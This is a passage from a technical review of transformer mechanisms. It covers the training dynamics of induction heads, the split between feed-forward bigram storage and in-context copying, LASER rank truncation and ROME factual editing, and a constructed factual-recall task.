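updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives only 390 updates, but 820 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and adding model size to the formula did not significantly improve it. The window that Olsson and colleagues found therefore probably depends partly on their batch and context sizes.

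Few public models allow this kind of test. The first checkpoint of the OLMo models comes after about 4 billion tokens, by which time the induction heads have probably formed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares induction across Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models of about a billion parameters and documents limits on the available checkpoints.

Some specialised heads appear abruptly long after the first few billion tokens of training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which fetch information from elsewhere in the context, at 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose about 3.5-fold. This was a single training run, and the timing may depend on its data mixture or learning-rate schedule.

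### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) investigates what causes the jump by intervening during training. A two-layer attention-only model saw two labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then had to label a third picture from one of the same two classes. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. The model soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the context, which gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then rose quickly to 99.99%.

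Several of the second layer's eight heads had become strong induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other made almost no difference. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. Removing one head at a time can therefore hide a head's usefulness, because the others compensate. The model still learned the task with only one second-layer head active throughout training, whichever head that was, but it learned more slowly.

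Singh and colleagues then clamped parts of the circuit in a model with one active second-layer head. Clamping a part means replacing its activations with ideal ones, starting at the first step of training, so that only the other parts have to learn.

| Clamped from the start | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
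| Whole first layer | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a transition lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Nearly exponential fall in loss |
| First layer and matching | Exponential fall in loss |

They identified three subcircuits from these runs. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, one matches the query to the right key, and one copies the attended label to the output. These correspond roughly to the three attention memories of Bietti and colleagues. The matching and copying subcircuits each learn smoothly when the other two already work, but the transition appears when two or more have to learn together.

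The subcircuits also explain changes in the transition's timing. Increasing the number of character classes or labels delayed it. With the other two subcircuits clamped, more classes slowed matching but not copying, and more labels did the opposite. Bietti and colleagues had guessed at a similar division in their Shakespeare task, where random triggers seemed to slow learning in the key-query matrices and rare triggers seemed to slow it in the output memory. Singh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

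### How smooth growth becomes a sudden drop

Singh and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with three vectors that a model has to learn through their product. The effect is already visible with three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and the loss $\tfrac12(1 - abc)^2$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, $a$ grows at the rate

$$\dot a = bc\,(1 - abc),$$

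and $b$ and $c$ follow the same rule. Each number's growth is proportional to the product of the other two, so if all three are small, all three grow slowly.

If they all start at 0.1, they take 5 units of time to reach 0.2, and the loss falls by only 1.4%. They reach 0.5 at time 8.1 and 0.95 at time 9.8, and between those two times the loss falls from 77% to 2% of its starting value. The equations contain no threshold and the loss falls smoothly, so this drop is sudden only compared with the long plateau before it. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, there is no plateau, and the loss halves within 0.35 units.

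The choice of measure can make a transition look sharper than it is. Accuracy stays the same when the correct token climbs from the bottom of the ranking to second place, and Aoyama and colleagues saw accuracy rise slightly later than their other measures. But this can't fully explain why induction heads appear abruptly, because the loss and the heads' attention are continuous and also change quickly.

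### The sparse-attention account

In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues analyse a still simpler case, in which a model must find one relevant token among many. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ of dimension $d$, and the target is $W^* x_T$, where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. The model predicts

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(a)_t\, x_t$$

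and has to learn both the matrix $W$ and the attention scores $a$. It trains the scores directly, so attention depends only on position.

If $W$ starts at zero and attention starts uniform, two numbers describe the whole of training. One is $w$, the component of $W$ along $W^*$, which should reach $\sqrt d$. The other is $\Delta$, the lead of the last token's score over the others. The attention on the last token is then $\alpha = 1/(1 + (T-1)e^{-\Delta})$, and gradient flow gives

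$$\dot w = \frac{\alpha\,\delta - (1-\alpha)\,\nu}{d}, \qquad \dot\Delta = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,w\,(\delta + \nu)}{d}.$$

Here $\delta = \sqrt d - \alpha w$ is how far the model's response to the relevant token falls short of the target, and $\nu = w(1-\alpha)/(T-1)$ is its unwanted response to each irrelevant token. At the start $w = 0$, so $\Delta$ does not move at all. The matrix does learn, but slowly, because the relevant token has only $1/T$ of the attention. Near the start the solution is

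$$w \approx \sinh(\lambda t), \qquad \Delta \approx \cosh(\lambda t) - 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt d\,T}.$$

At first $w$ grows in proportion to time and $\Delta$ only in proportion to time squared, so attention lags behind the matrix, as it lagged behind the output memory in the induction-head proofs. Then $w$ and $\Delta$ speed up each other's growth. The softmax also sharpens the change. With $T = 512$, the right token gets 4% of the attention when its attention score leads the others by 3, 44% when it leads by 6, and 94% when it leads by 9.

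The time the loss takes to fall by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ is about

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\big(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\big).$$

Apart from the logarithm, doubling the sequence length doubles the length of the plateau. If the relevant token appears $B$ times in the sequence, it starts with $B$ times the attention, so $T/B$ replaces $T$ in the formula. In simulations of this model, the plateau length scaled as $T^{0.99} B^{-0.99} d^{0.49}$, very close to the prediction.

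Repetition across the training data also shortens the plateau. Suppose that in a fraction $p$ of sequences the relevant token is always the same vector. The model quickly learns the right output for that vector, which raises its attention to the relevant position. This increased attention speeds up learning for all other vectors. The predicted plateau length is proportional to $\sqrt d\,T/\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$, so with $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$ it is about four times shorter than with no repetition. The advantage is temporary, because the less common directions ultimately take longer to learn.

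Zucchet and colleagues next trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a recall task. The context held pairs of tokens, and the model had to give the partner of a repeated token, which requires an induction head. The number of training steps before the ability emerged grew as the 0.79th power of the vocabulary size and the 2.25th power of the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs required almost five times as many steps. An induction head involves learning two attention patterns instead of the toy model's one, which may explain the higher exponent for the number of pairs. That exponent is also close to the square law that *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derived for the attention parts of its reduced model.

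Repetition within the context made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to twice as soon. Too much repetition led the model to learn rules that fail on new data, such as choosing the most frequent partner. The exponents also depend on the optimiser. In a more realistic version of the regression task, the plateau was much longer with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers.

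### The four-phase account

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, ask why a model learns simple patterns first and then appears to stall. Each token in their task is a single random number, and the model has two outputs. The first should equal the token two places back, multiplied by $m/(1+m)$. The second should equal the output of an induction head, multiplied by $1/(1+m)$. A large $m$ therefore means that the simple pattern dominates the loss. The induction target is

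$$\sum_s x_s\,\pi_s, \qquad \pi_s \propto \exp\!\big(w_*^2\, x_T\, x_{s-1}\big),$$

where $w_*$ sets how sharply the head matches the current token $x_T$ to earlier ones.

They train the first layer alone until it attends to the previous token, and then train only the second. One second-layer head uses only positions and learns the simple pattern. The other compares tokens, with a query weight and a key weight that stay equal in size during training. Call this common size $w$ and its starting value $\sigma_0$. For small $\sigma_0$ and long sequences, the theorem describes four phases:

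1. The simple pattern's loss falls to 1% of its starting value in a time that does not depend on $T$, while the induction loss stays above 99%.
2. The induction loss remains on a plateau.
3. The induction head emerges.
4. Both losses converge to zero.

The plateau lasts for a time proportional to

$$\frac{(1+m)^2\,T\,\log(1/\sigma_0)}{w_*^2}.$$

The logarithm arises because the positional and matching scores depend differently on their parameters. Positional scores are linear in their parameter, which therefore moves at a normal speed from the start. The matching score depends on the product of the query and key weights, so the gradient of each is proportional to the other. If both are tiny, both barely move, and $w$ grows exponentially from $\sigma_0$. If $w$ grew exponentially all the way from 0.01 to 0.49, it would be only 0.07 halfway through that time, and its square, which sets the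 attention scores, would be 2% of its final value.

The factor $(1+m)^2 T$ arises because the induction part contributes so little to the loss. Its target is scaled by $1/(1+m)$. For moderate $w_*$, the target is also an average over many tokens, so its variance shrinks roughly as $1/T$. Raising $m$ from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times longer.

This explanation differs from that of Zucchet and colleagues, even though both plateaus lengthen with $T$. In the sparse-attention model, attention learns only after the output matrix does, and the model can start from exactly zero. In the four-phase model, the query and key weights each depend on the other to grow, so if both started at zero they would stay there. Training a real transformer updates all of these weights, so both effects could occur at once. The four-phase theorem cannot explain any delay caused by the previous-token head, because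 that head is already in place when the plateau begins.

### Context length, repetition and task mixture

| Change | Sparse-attention account | Four-phase account | Natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Later, roughly in proportion to length | Later, in proportion to length | Fewer updates, but more tokens |
| More repetition in context | Earlier | Not modelled | Faster rise, no clear change in onset |
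| More weight on a simpler task | Not modelled | Later, as $(1+m)^2$ | Not tested |
| Smaller starting weights | Not modelled | Later, as $\log(1/\sigma_0)$ | Not tested |
| Positional and matching weights | Not compared | Positional first | Consistent in one small model |

On web text, doubling the context length cut the number of updates before onset by about 35% but raised the number of tokens by about 30%. Aoyama and colleagues argue that a longer context gives the model more tokens per update, contains more repeated pairs, and makes the right token harder to find. This may explain the apparent contradiction in the first row, since the recall task isolates the third effect, while the first two seem to dominate in ordinary text. They also report some evidence of the third effect in their own models. Neither theory could have predicted the role of batch size, since both assume the exact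 average gradient over infinite data, which a larger batch cannot improve.

Aoyama and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by varying the share of text chunks that contained a repeated pair, while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. More repetition made the heads stronger and made them form faster once they had started. The heads also tended to start forming earlier, as the sparse-attention account predicts, but this trend was not statistically significant. Their measure of repetition also differs from $B$, because it counts chunks with at least one repeat, not how often the relevant token recurs.

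Evidence on task mixture comes only from artificial data. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, models trained on Markov chains first predicted from how often each token had occurred in the context, then switched rapidly to pair statistics. The availability of the simpler solution delayed the better one. In the four-phase model, the simple pattern and the induction head feed separate outputs, so they do not compete in this way. The simple task delays induction only by taking a larger share of the loss. Musat and colleagues described another cause of delay, in which memorised pairs remove examples that would have taught the model to copy.

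Wang and colleagues checked their separation of time scales on natural text by training a standard two-layer transformer on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The positional parameters grew first. The key-query matrices grew slowly and then roughly exponentially, and the loss left its plateau as they grew. This supports the order of events but not the formula for the plateau's length, since they did not vary the context length or the task mixture in that experiment.

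Both theories predict that induction heads may take a long time to form, but neither predicts that they will fail to form. Aoyama and colleagues found failures when they trained models on text generated from natural bigram statistics. They controlled the share $f$ of tokens that repeat an earlier token and the probability $r$ that the same successor follows again. Across 60 models, the boundary between success and failure lay near $r = 0.156\,f^{-0.378}$. At this boundary, the successor recurs about 37% of the time if one token in ten is a repeat, and about 89% of the time if one in a hundred is. The boundary might shift with more training, because a finite run can't show whether a head will never form or is still on a very long plateau.

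## Which layers store common word pairs, and which copy from context?

After "John gave a book to", the next word could be "the", which often follows "to", or "Mary", if the text has mentioned her. A model can predict "the" from bigram statistics alone, but it needs the context to predict "Mary". In ordinary text, these two kinds of knowledge often apply at the same position, whereas in the trigger task of Bietti and colleagues they mostly applied at different ones.

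In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) put common word pairs in direct competition with copying from context. They use "distributional association" for a prediction that depends only on the last token, and "in-context reasoning" for one that combines several tokens from the context.

### A trigger with two possible successors

The noisy recall task has a single fixed trigger $q$. Each sequence has its own correct token $\bar y$, drawn uniformly from 65 characters. Each occurrence of the trigger is followed by $\bar y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, or by a generic token $g$ with probability $\alpha$. The generic token is the same in all sequences and represents a common word like "the". Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the loss is computed only on the prediction of the token that follows it. Training used $\alpha = 0.5$.

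The best possible prediction gives half the probability to $g$ and half to $\bar y$, and a two-layer transformer learned roughly this. Chen and colleagues then deleted its second feed-forward layer without retraining, and the probability of $\bar y$ rose to about 0.98. Nearly all of the probability on $g$ had come from that layer, while attention contributed almost only to $\bar y$. The deletion made the model worse at the task it was trained on, where $g$ is correct half the time. It is an improvement only if $g$ counts as noise, as in their tests, which set $\alpha$ to zero.

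They also fed the embeddings of single characters into the second feed-forward layer and read off the scores. The generic token $g$ scored high for every character, not just for the trigger. Training applied the loss only after a trigger, so nothing discouraged the layer from predicting $g$ elsewhere. The layer therefore learned something closer to a constant preference for $g$ than to a stored pair.

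The generic token can end up in different layers. In the main experiment, both feed-forward layers were non-linear, and deleting the first made the model predict $g$ with high probability. When the second layer was linear, deleting either layer helped, but deleting the first helped more.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns it first

The model gave the generic token a probability close to 1 within about five training steps, and learned to copy from context only later. To explain this order, Chen and colleagues analysed the first gradient step in a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward matrix $W_F$, both initialised at zero. The embedding at each position in this simpler model already includes the previous token, so the model needs no previous-token head.

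The feed-forward matrix reads only the last token, which is always the trigger. Every training example therefore adds to the same column of associations, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples have $g$ as their answer. The value matrix $W_V$ reads the average of the whole context, in which any one ordinary token $k$ makes up only about $1/N$. For large $N$, a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w_U(g)^\top W_F\, w_E(q) \approx \eta\,\alpha, \qquad w_U(g)^\top W_V\, w_E(k) \approx \frac{\eta\,\alpha}{N}.$$

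With 65 characters and $\alpha = 0.5$, the two strengths are about $0.5\,\eta$ and $0.008\,\eta$. The key-query matrix does not change yet because the value matrix is still zero.

A larger step size for $W_V$ could make up the difference in size, but it would also amplify the sampling noise in the gradient. The feed-forward matrix can learn the generic token reliably in one step from a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of $N$, while the guarantee for the value matrix requires a number proportional to $N$. Chen and colleagues regard this noise as the key reason for the division of labour.

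Noise probably matters less in the paper's experiment. Its variance formulas imply that a batch of 512 sequences of 256 characters estimates both strengths to within about 5%, so the difference in size seems the more likely cause. Noise would matter more in a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 2,048 tokens, the same formulas imply that the value matrix's signal would be about seven times noisier, relative to its size, than the feed-forward signal.

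### How attention learns to skip the generic token

An ordinary induction head attends to every position that follows a trigger. In the noisy task, half of these positions hold $g$, but the trained head attends almost only to those that hold $\bar y$. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on noisy sequences after training it without noise. Its head had attended to all the positions after triggers, but fine-tuning shifted its attention to those that hold $\bar y$.

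This happens because attention to a position helps only if that position raises an output the model still underpredicts. Once the feed-forward matrix $W_F$ gives $g$ the right probability, more attention to $g$ corrects no error. The model still underpredicts the correct token, so the gradient step increases attention to positions that hold it. With infinite data, one step on the key-query matrix produces a preference of order at least $N^{-3}$ for positions after the trigger and, among those positions, a weaker preference of order at least $N^{-4}$ for ordinary tokens over $g$.

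In the two-layer model, the second layer's key-query memory then has roughly the form

$$w_E(q)\,\big(\Phi\, w_E(q) - c\, w_E(g)\big)^\top, \qquad c > 0,$$

where $\Phi$ is the first layer's map for the copied previous token. The first term is the usual trigger match. The second is an association with negative strength, which lowers the score of any position that holds $g$.

A rougher calculation for the phase before $W_F$ has finished learning also finds that attention avoids $g$, but only because $g$ is rarer in the sequences than an ordinary token. Chen and colleagues point out that the result would reverse if $g$ were more common. This seriously limits how well the calculation applies to English, where "the" is among the most common words.

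### When the context contradicts what the model learned

The generic token is compatible with the context, but trained knowledge can also contradict the context. In the hand-built transformer of Wang and Sato, a token's score is its bigram log-probability plus $\tau$ times the fraction of $q$'s successors in the context that are that token. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so trained knowledge in this model can only lower a token's score. A pair that never occurred in training would have a log-probability of minus infinity, which no amount of context could offset, so the construction replaces zero probabilities with a small number $\epsilon$.

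Suppose the context contains two unfamiliar successors of $q$, and the strongest trained association has probability $p$. Only these three tokens can have the highest score. If the two successors appear equally often, each scores $\log \epsilon + \tau/2$, and the trained answer scores higher when $\log(p/\epsilon)$ exceeds $\tau/2$. With $p = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $\tau = 12$, the trained answer leads by 2.5. If only one successor appears, it scores $\log\epsilon + \tau$, which is 3.5 higher than the trained answer for the same values.

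In the capital–country experiment, this explains the third answers the model learned when the two partners were equally common, but not those it learned when one partner made up nearly all the occurrences.

The formula also shows why the noisy recall result depends on both kinds of layer. Deleting the feed-forward layer removes the logarithm and leaves only the shares. In the hand-built model, $g$ and $\bar y$ would then have nearly equal scores, because each follows the trigger about half the time. The trained model gave $\bar y$ a probability of 0.98 because its attention had also learned to skip $g$.

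### One matrix that holds both

Without feed-forward layers, the attention matrices have to store the generic token as well. Chen and colleagues study this with a single linear memory, in which each input $i$ has output $i$ with probability $1 - \alpha$ and $g$ with probability $\alpha$. For two inputs, with orthonormal embeddings and gradient flow from zero, the matrix always has the form

$$W = \beta_1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \beta_2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

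where the columns are the inputs and the rows are output 1, output 2 and $g$. The first pattern tells the inputs apart. The second is the same for both inputs and sets the score of $g$ relative to the others. Each pattern has rank one and the two are orthogonal, so this is also the SVD.

Training makes the right output lead $g$ by $\beta_1 + 3\beta_2$, which settles at $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. Meanwhile $\beta_1$ keeps growing, at half the logarithm of the training time, to suppress the wrong output. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta_1 = 4$, for example, $\beta_2$ is about $-1.05$ and the singular values are 8 and 3.6. Deleting the smaller one gives

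$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.95 & -5.05 \\ -5.05 & 2.95 \\ 2.10 & 2.10 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probability of the right output rises from 0.70 to 0.98, and that of $g$ falls from 0.30 to 0.02. With further training, the truncated matrix's probability for $g$ goes to zero. Training itself never truncates the matrix, and the full matrix still predicts $g$ 30% of the time.

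Truncation works here because the shared pattern is weaker than the associations. In the two-by-two memory that introduced the SVD, the shared pattern was stronger, so truncation erased the associations. Chen and colleagues prove their result for two inputs and $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4. With more inputs, the generic token still occupies a low-rank part of the matrix, but whether that part has the smallest singular values depends on $\alpha$. If it doesn't, ordinary truncation removes associations instead.

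The result was much weaker in a trained two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Keeping 5% of the rank of one matrix in the first attention layer improved the model's predictions of the right token only slightly, and keeping 1% ruined them.

### Truncating trained language models

The idea of deleting small singular values came from an experiment on real models in *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), which introduced layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. Without retraining the model, LASER replaces one weight matrix $W = \sum_i \sigma_i a_i b_i^\top$ with the sum of its largest terms, keeping a fraction $\rho$ of the full rank. A search chooses the matrix and $\rho$ using 20% of a dataset, and the other 80% is the test set.

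On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, LASER raised the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J from 13.1% to 24.0%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 35.6% to 37.6%. The large improvements came from truncating the feed-forward matrices of later layers, while truncating those of early layers hurt performance. Greatly reducing the rank of attention matrices had little effect. The questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation tended to be about facts that were rare in its training data.

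Before truncation, GPT-J often answered these questions with words such as "the" or "of". In an example with Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, Chen and colleagues kept 1.25% of the rank of one feed-forward matrix in the last layer and gave the model the prompt "Madrid is located in".

| Next token | Full model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
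| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

The full model correctly named the country when it continued with "the north of Spain", and the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of" produced "Spain" without truncation. Some of LASER's gain on factual questions may therefore come from making the model answer immediately in the form the test expects, rather than from better access to the fact.

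The example also complicates the idea that feed-forward layers hold the facts. Chen and colleagues count the answer "Spain" as in-context reasoning because it depends on "Madrid" as well as "in". But the link between Madrid and Spain must come from the weights, and it is still there after the truncation, so the model must store it either in other layers or in the part of the matrix that remains.

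Sharma and colleagues also tried keeping only the small singular values. The model then gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the matrix holds several conflicting answers, which add up to a generic word. Chen and colleagues instead treat the generic word as a separate association, which accounts for "the" but not for the wrong answers of the right type. Interference between similar facts could produce those wrong answers, but neither paper tests this.

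### The same order in Pythia's checkpoints

Pythia's public checkpoints show when the competing predictions appear. Chen and colleagues used 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. From about step 10 to step 1,000, Pythia-1B consistently predicted "the", even though it does not occur in the sentence. The probability of the right name began to rise after step 500, and after step 2,000 it was higher than that of either "the" or the other name. The Madrid prompt showed the same order, with "the" early and "Spain" later.

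By step 14,000, the right name was 2.3 times as probable as "the" in the full model and 12.3 times as probable after LASER truncation. Truncation also raised the ratio of the probability of "Spain" to that of "the" from 0.16 to 11.3. Smaller Pythia models also learned to predict "the" after prepositions within about 10 steps.

This order is consistent with the gradient argument, but also with other explanations. "The" follows prepositions very often and can be predicted from one token, whereas predicting the right name requires several attention heads to work together. Either fact could make the model learn the name later, even if gradient noise were the same for both words.

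### How truncation has fared since

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the effect depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. Chen and colleagues truncated one late feed-forward matrix to 2% of its rank and measured accuracy in per cent before and after:

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
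| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation helps with one or two examples and hurts with four or eight. This may be because the additional examples already teach the model the expected form of the answer, so truncation only removes information. LASER also made GPT-J worse at predicting its own training data, raising perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

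Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, made the search much cheaper. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, the derivative of the loss with respect to one singular value is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = a_i^\top G\, b_i,$$

which estimates the effect of shrinking that component without trying it. They used these derivatives on 100 examples to choose a few matrices, and split each matrix into blocks of rows with a separate SVD for each. On GPT-J this was 52 times faster than LASER, with an average gain of 9.2 percentage points over eight datasets, against 8.2 for LASER. On the smaller RoBERTa it gained slightly less than LASER. They argue that 100 examples suffice because adapting to a dataset mostly means adapting to the style of its prompts, which supports the suspicion about answer format. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights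 in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the truncation from single matrices to tensors of weights.

Other work shows that small singular values can be important. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) divided the singular values of Pythia's matrices into tenths and removed one tenth at a time from all matrices of a given type. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

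They then fine-tuned the language model BERT to answer yes–no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning relies on the corresponding directions, and that LASER succeeded because it was tested on models without fine-tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction-tuned Llama model in the table also gained from truncation when the prompt had one or two examples. The methods also differ in that Staats and colleagues truncate nearly every matrix in BERT, while LASER truncates one matrix, which a search selects because truncating it helps.

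Timing is also a problem for the idea that small singular values hold generic words. Staats and colleagues followed a middle layer of Pythia through training and found that the smallest singular directions of its feed-forward matrices began to align with the model's activations only in the later stages, but Pythia learns "the" within the first few steps. A generic association could move to smaller singular values as other associations outgrow it, but neither study tracks a single association through the spectrum.

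### Writing one new association

Truncation changes every association that uses the deleted directions, whereas model editing aims to change only one. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory, whose keys are the layer's hidden activations and whose values are the vectors the layer adds to the residual stream.

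The columns of $K$ are the existing keys, and the columns of $V$ are their values. ROME assumes that the trained matrix $W$ minimises the squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. To change a fact about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, it takes the key $k_*$ that the layer computes for that subject and finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix $W + \Delta$ must map $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ while keeping the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible.

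Because $W$ is a least-squares solution, its errors are orthogonal to the keys, $(WK - V)K^\top = 0$. The cross terms therefore vanish, and the new error is the old one plus $\lVert \Delta K\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top)$, where $C = KK^\top$ records how strongly the existing keys use each direction. The task is to minimise this extra error subject to $\Delta k_* = v_* - Wk_*$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\Delta C = \lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\lambda$, so $\Delta = \lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ if $C$ is invertible. The constraint then fixes $\lambda$:

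$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The update is a single outer product. If the existing keys use all directions equally, it reduces to Kohonen's rule applied to the part of the value that the memory gets wrong. Otherwise, $C^{-1}$ turns the update away from heavily used directions.

For a two-dimensional example, let $C$ have 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so that existing keys use the first direction far more than the second, and let $k_* = (1,1)$. A plain outer product would change the outputs for the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ by half of $v_* - Wk_*$ each. ROME changes the first output by 10% of $v_* - Wk_*$ and the second by 90%. Changing the outputs for common keys less than those for rare ones keeps the average error low, but it could damage an unusual fact whose key is similar to $k_*$.

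### Does an edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues chose the layers to edit by causal tracing. They corrupted the subject's embeddings so that the model stopped giving the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject, had a strong effect. Edits in these layers worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

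Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference in the 2023 paper *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They found that the tracing result for a fact barely predicted which layer was best to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact. Sharma and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models store facts in fragments across layers.

We would also expect edits at other layers to succeed because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. A large enough new vector from one layer can outweigh an association stored in another. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can influence the answer, but the original fact may remain untouched.

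Deleting part of a model avoids this particular problem, but it may not identify a single location either. In the noisy recall model with a linear second feed-forward layer, deleting either feed-forward layer raised the probability of the right token. Sreeram and colleagues use gradients that measure the effect of the intervention itself, but these are still an imperfect guide. For many of their datasets, the five matrices with the best gradient scores included the one that LASER's full search had chosen. But when GPT-J had to infer a person's gender from a short biography, choosing from the top five gave 81.0% accuracy, while the full search reached 97.5%.

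## How does a transformer learn facts, and why does it guess before it knows them?

Finding where a trained language model stores a fact is hard, partly because nobody knows in advance what a stored fact should look like. Nichani and colleagues instead defined a recall task simple enough that they could write down weights that solve it, counted the parameters required, and then analysed how a simplified model learns the task.

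### A subject and a relation among noise

A fact in this task has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "France", "capital" and "Paris". With $S$ subjects, $R$ relations and one answer $a^*(s,r)$ for each pair, there are $SR$ facts. Each relation has its own set of at most $D$ possible answers. These sets do not overlap, so no token can be both a capital and a president.

Each training sequence has a subject and a relation at two random positions, random noise tokens at the other positions, and an end token last. The model needs both the subject and the relation to predict the answer, because the subject "France" alone leaves $R$ possible answers and the relation "capital" alone leaves up to $D$.

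The model has one attention layer, with $H$ heads of width $d_h$, and one feed-forward layer, with $m$ hidden units. This gives $4Hdd_h$ attention parameters and $2md$ feed-forward parameters. Each token $z$ has a random unit vector $\varphi(z)$, used as both its embedding and unembedding.

### Two places to store the answers

Nichani and colleagues give two constructions, and in both of them attention first filters out the noise. Each head has a list of subjects or relations to look for. Its key-query matrix is

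$$W_K^\top W_Q = \beta \sum_{z \in \text{list}} \varphi(z)\,\varphi(e)^\top + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\varphi(e)\,\varphi(e)^\top,$$

where $e$ is the end token, from which the head attends, and $\beta$ is large. Tokens on the list score about $\beta$, the end token scores $\beta/2$, and noise scores close to zero. If the sequence contains a listed token, the softmax puts nearly all the attention on it. If not, the head attends to the end token, which its output-value matrix maps to zero. Only the heads that have found the subject or the relation contribute anything.

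The first construction has no feed-forward layer and stores the answers in the output-value matrices, which map each listed token to the sum of all its answers. "France" adds one vote for Paris, one for the French president, and so on for all $R$ relations. "Capital" adds one vote for every capital. Paris therefore gets two votes, and every other token gets at most one. Interference between the random vectors can shift what each of the two words adds to a score by up to 0.2, so the right answer scores at least 1.6 and the others at most 1.4.

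The voting works only because the answer sets for different relations do not overlap. If they did, the vote could tie. Mozart, for example, was born in Salzburg and died in Vienna. Both cities are on his list and both are possible answers to "birthplace", so each would get two votes.

In the second construction, attention only delivers the two tokens. It projects the subject and the relation onto separate halves of the residual stream, giving $\tilde\varphi(s) + \tilde\varphi(r)$, and the feed-forward layer looks up the pair. A linear layer could again only add votes, but a non-linear one can respond to the combination. With enough hidden units, its output is roughly proportional to

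$$\sum_{s',\,r'} \varphi\big(a^*(s',r')\big)\,\big(\tilde\varphi(s')^\top\tilde\varphi(s)\big)^p\,\big(\tilde\varphi(r')^\top\tilde\varphi(r)\big)^k .$$

A stored fact contributes strongly only if both of its overlaps are large. At $d = 1{,}000$ and $p = 3$, a fact with the right relation but the wrong subject typically contributes about 0.01% as much as the correct fact, so overlapping answer sets aren't a problem here.

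Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the two constructions have these size requirements:

| | Attention only | Attention and feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| To filter out the noise | $Hd_h$ at least $S + R$ | $Hd_h$ at least $S + R$ |
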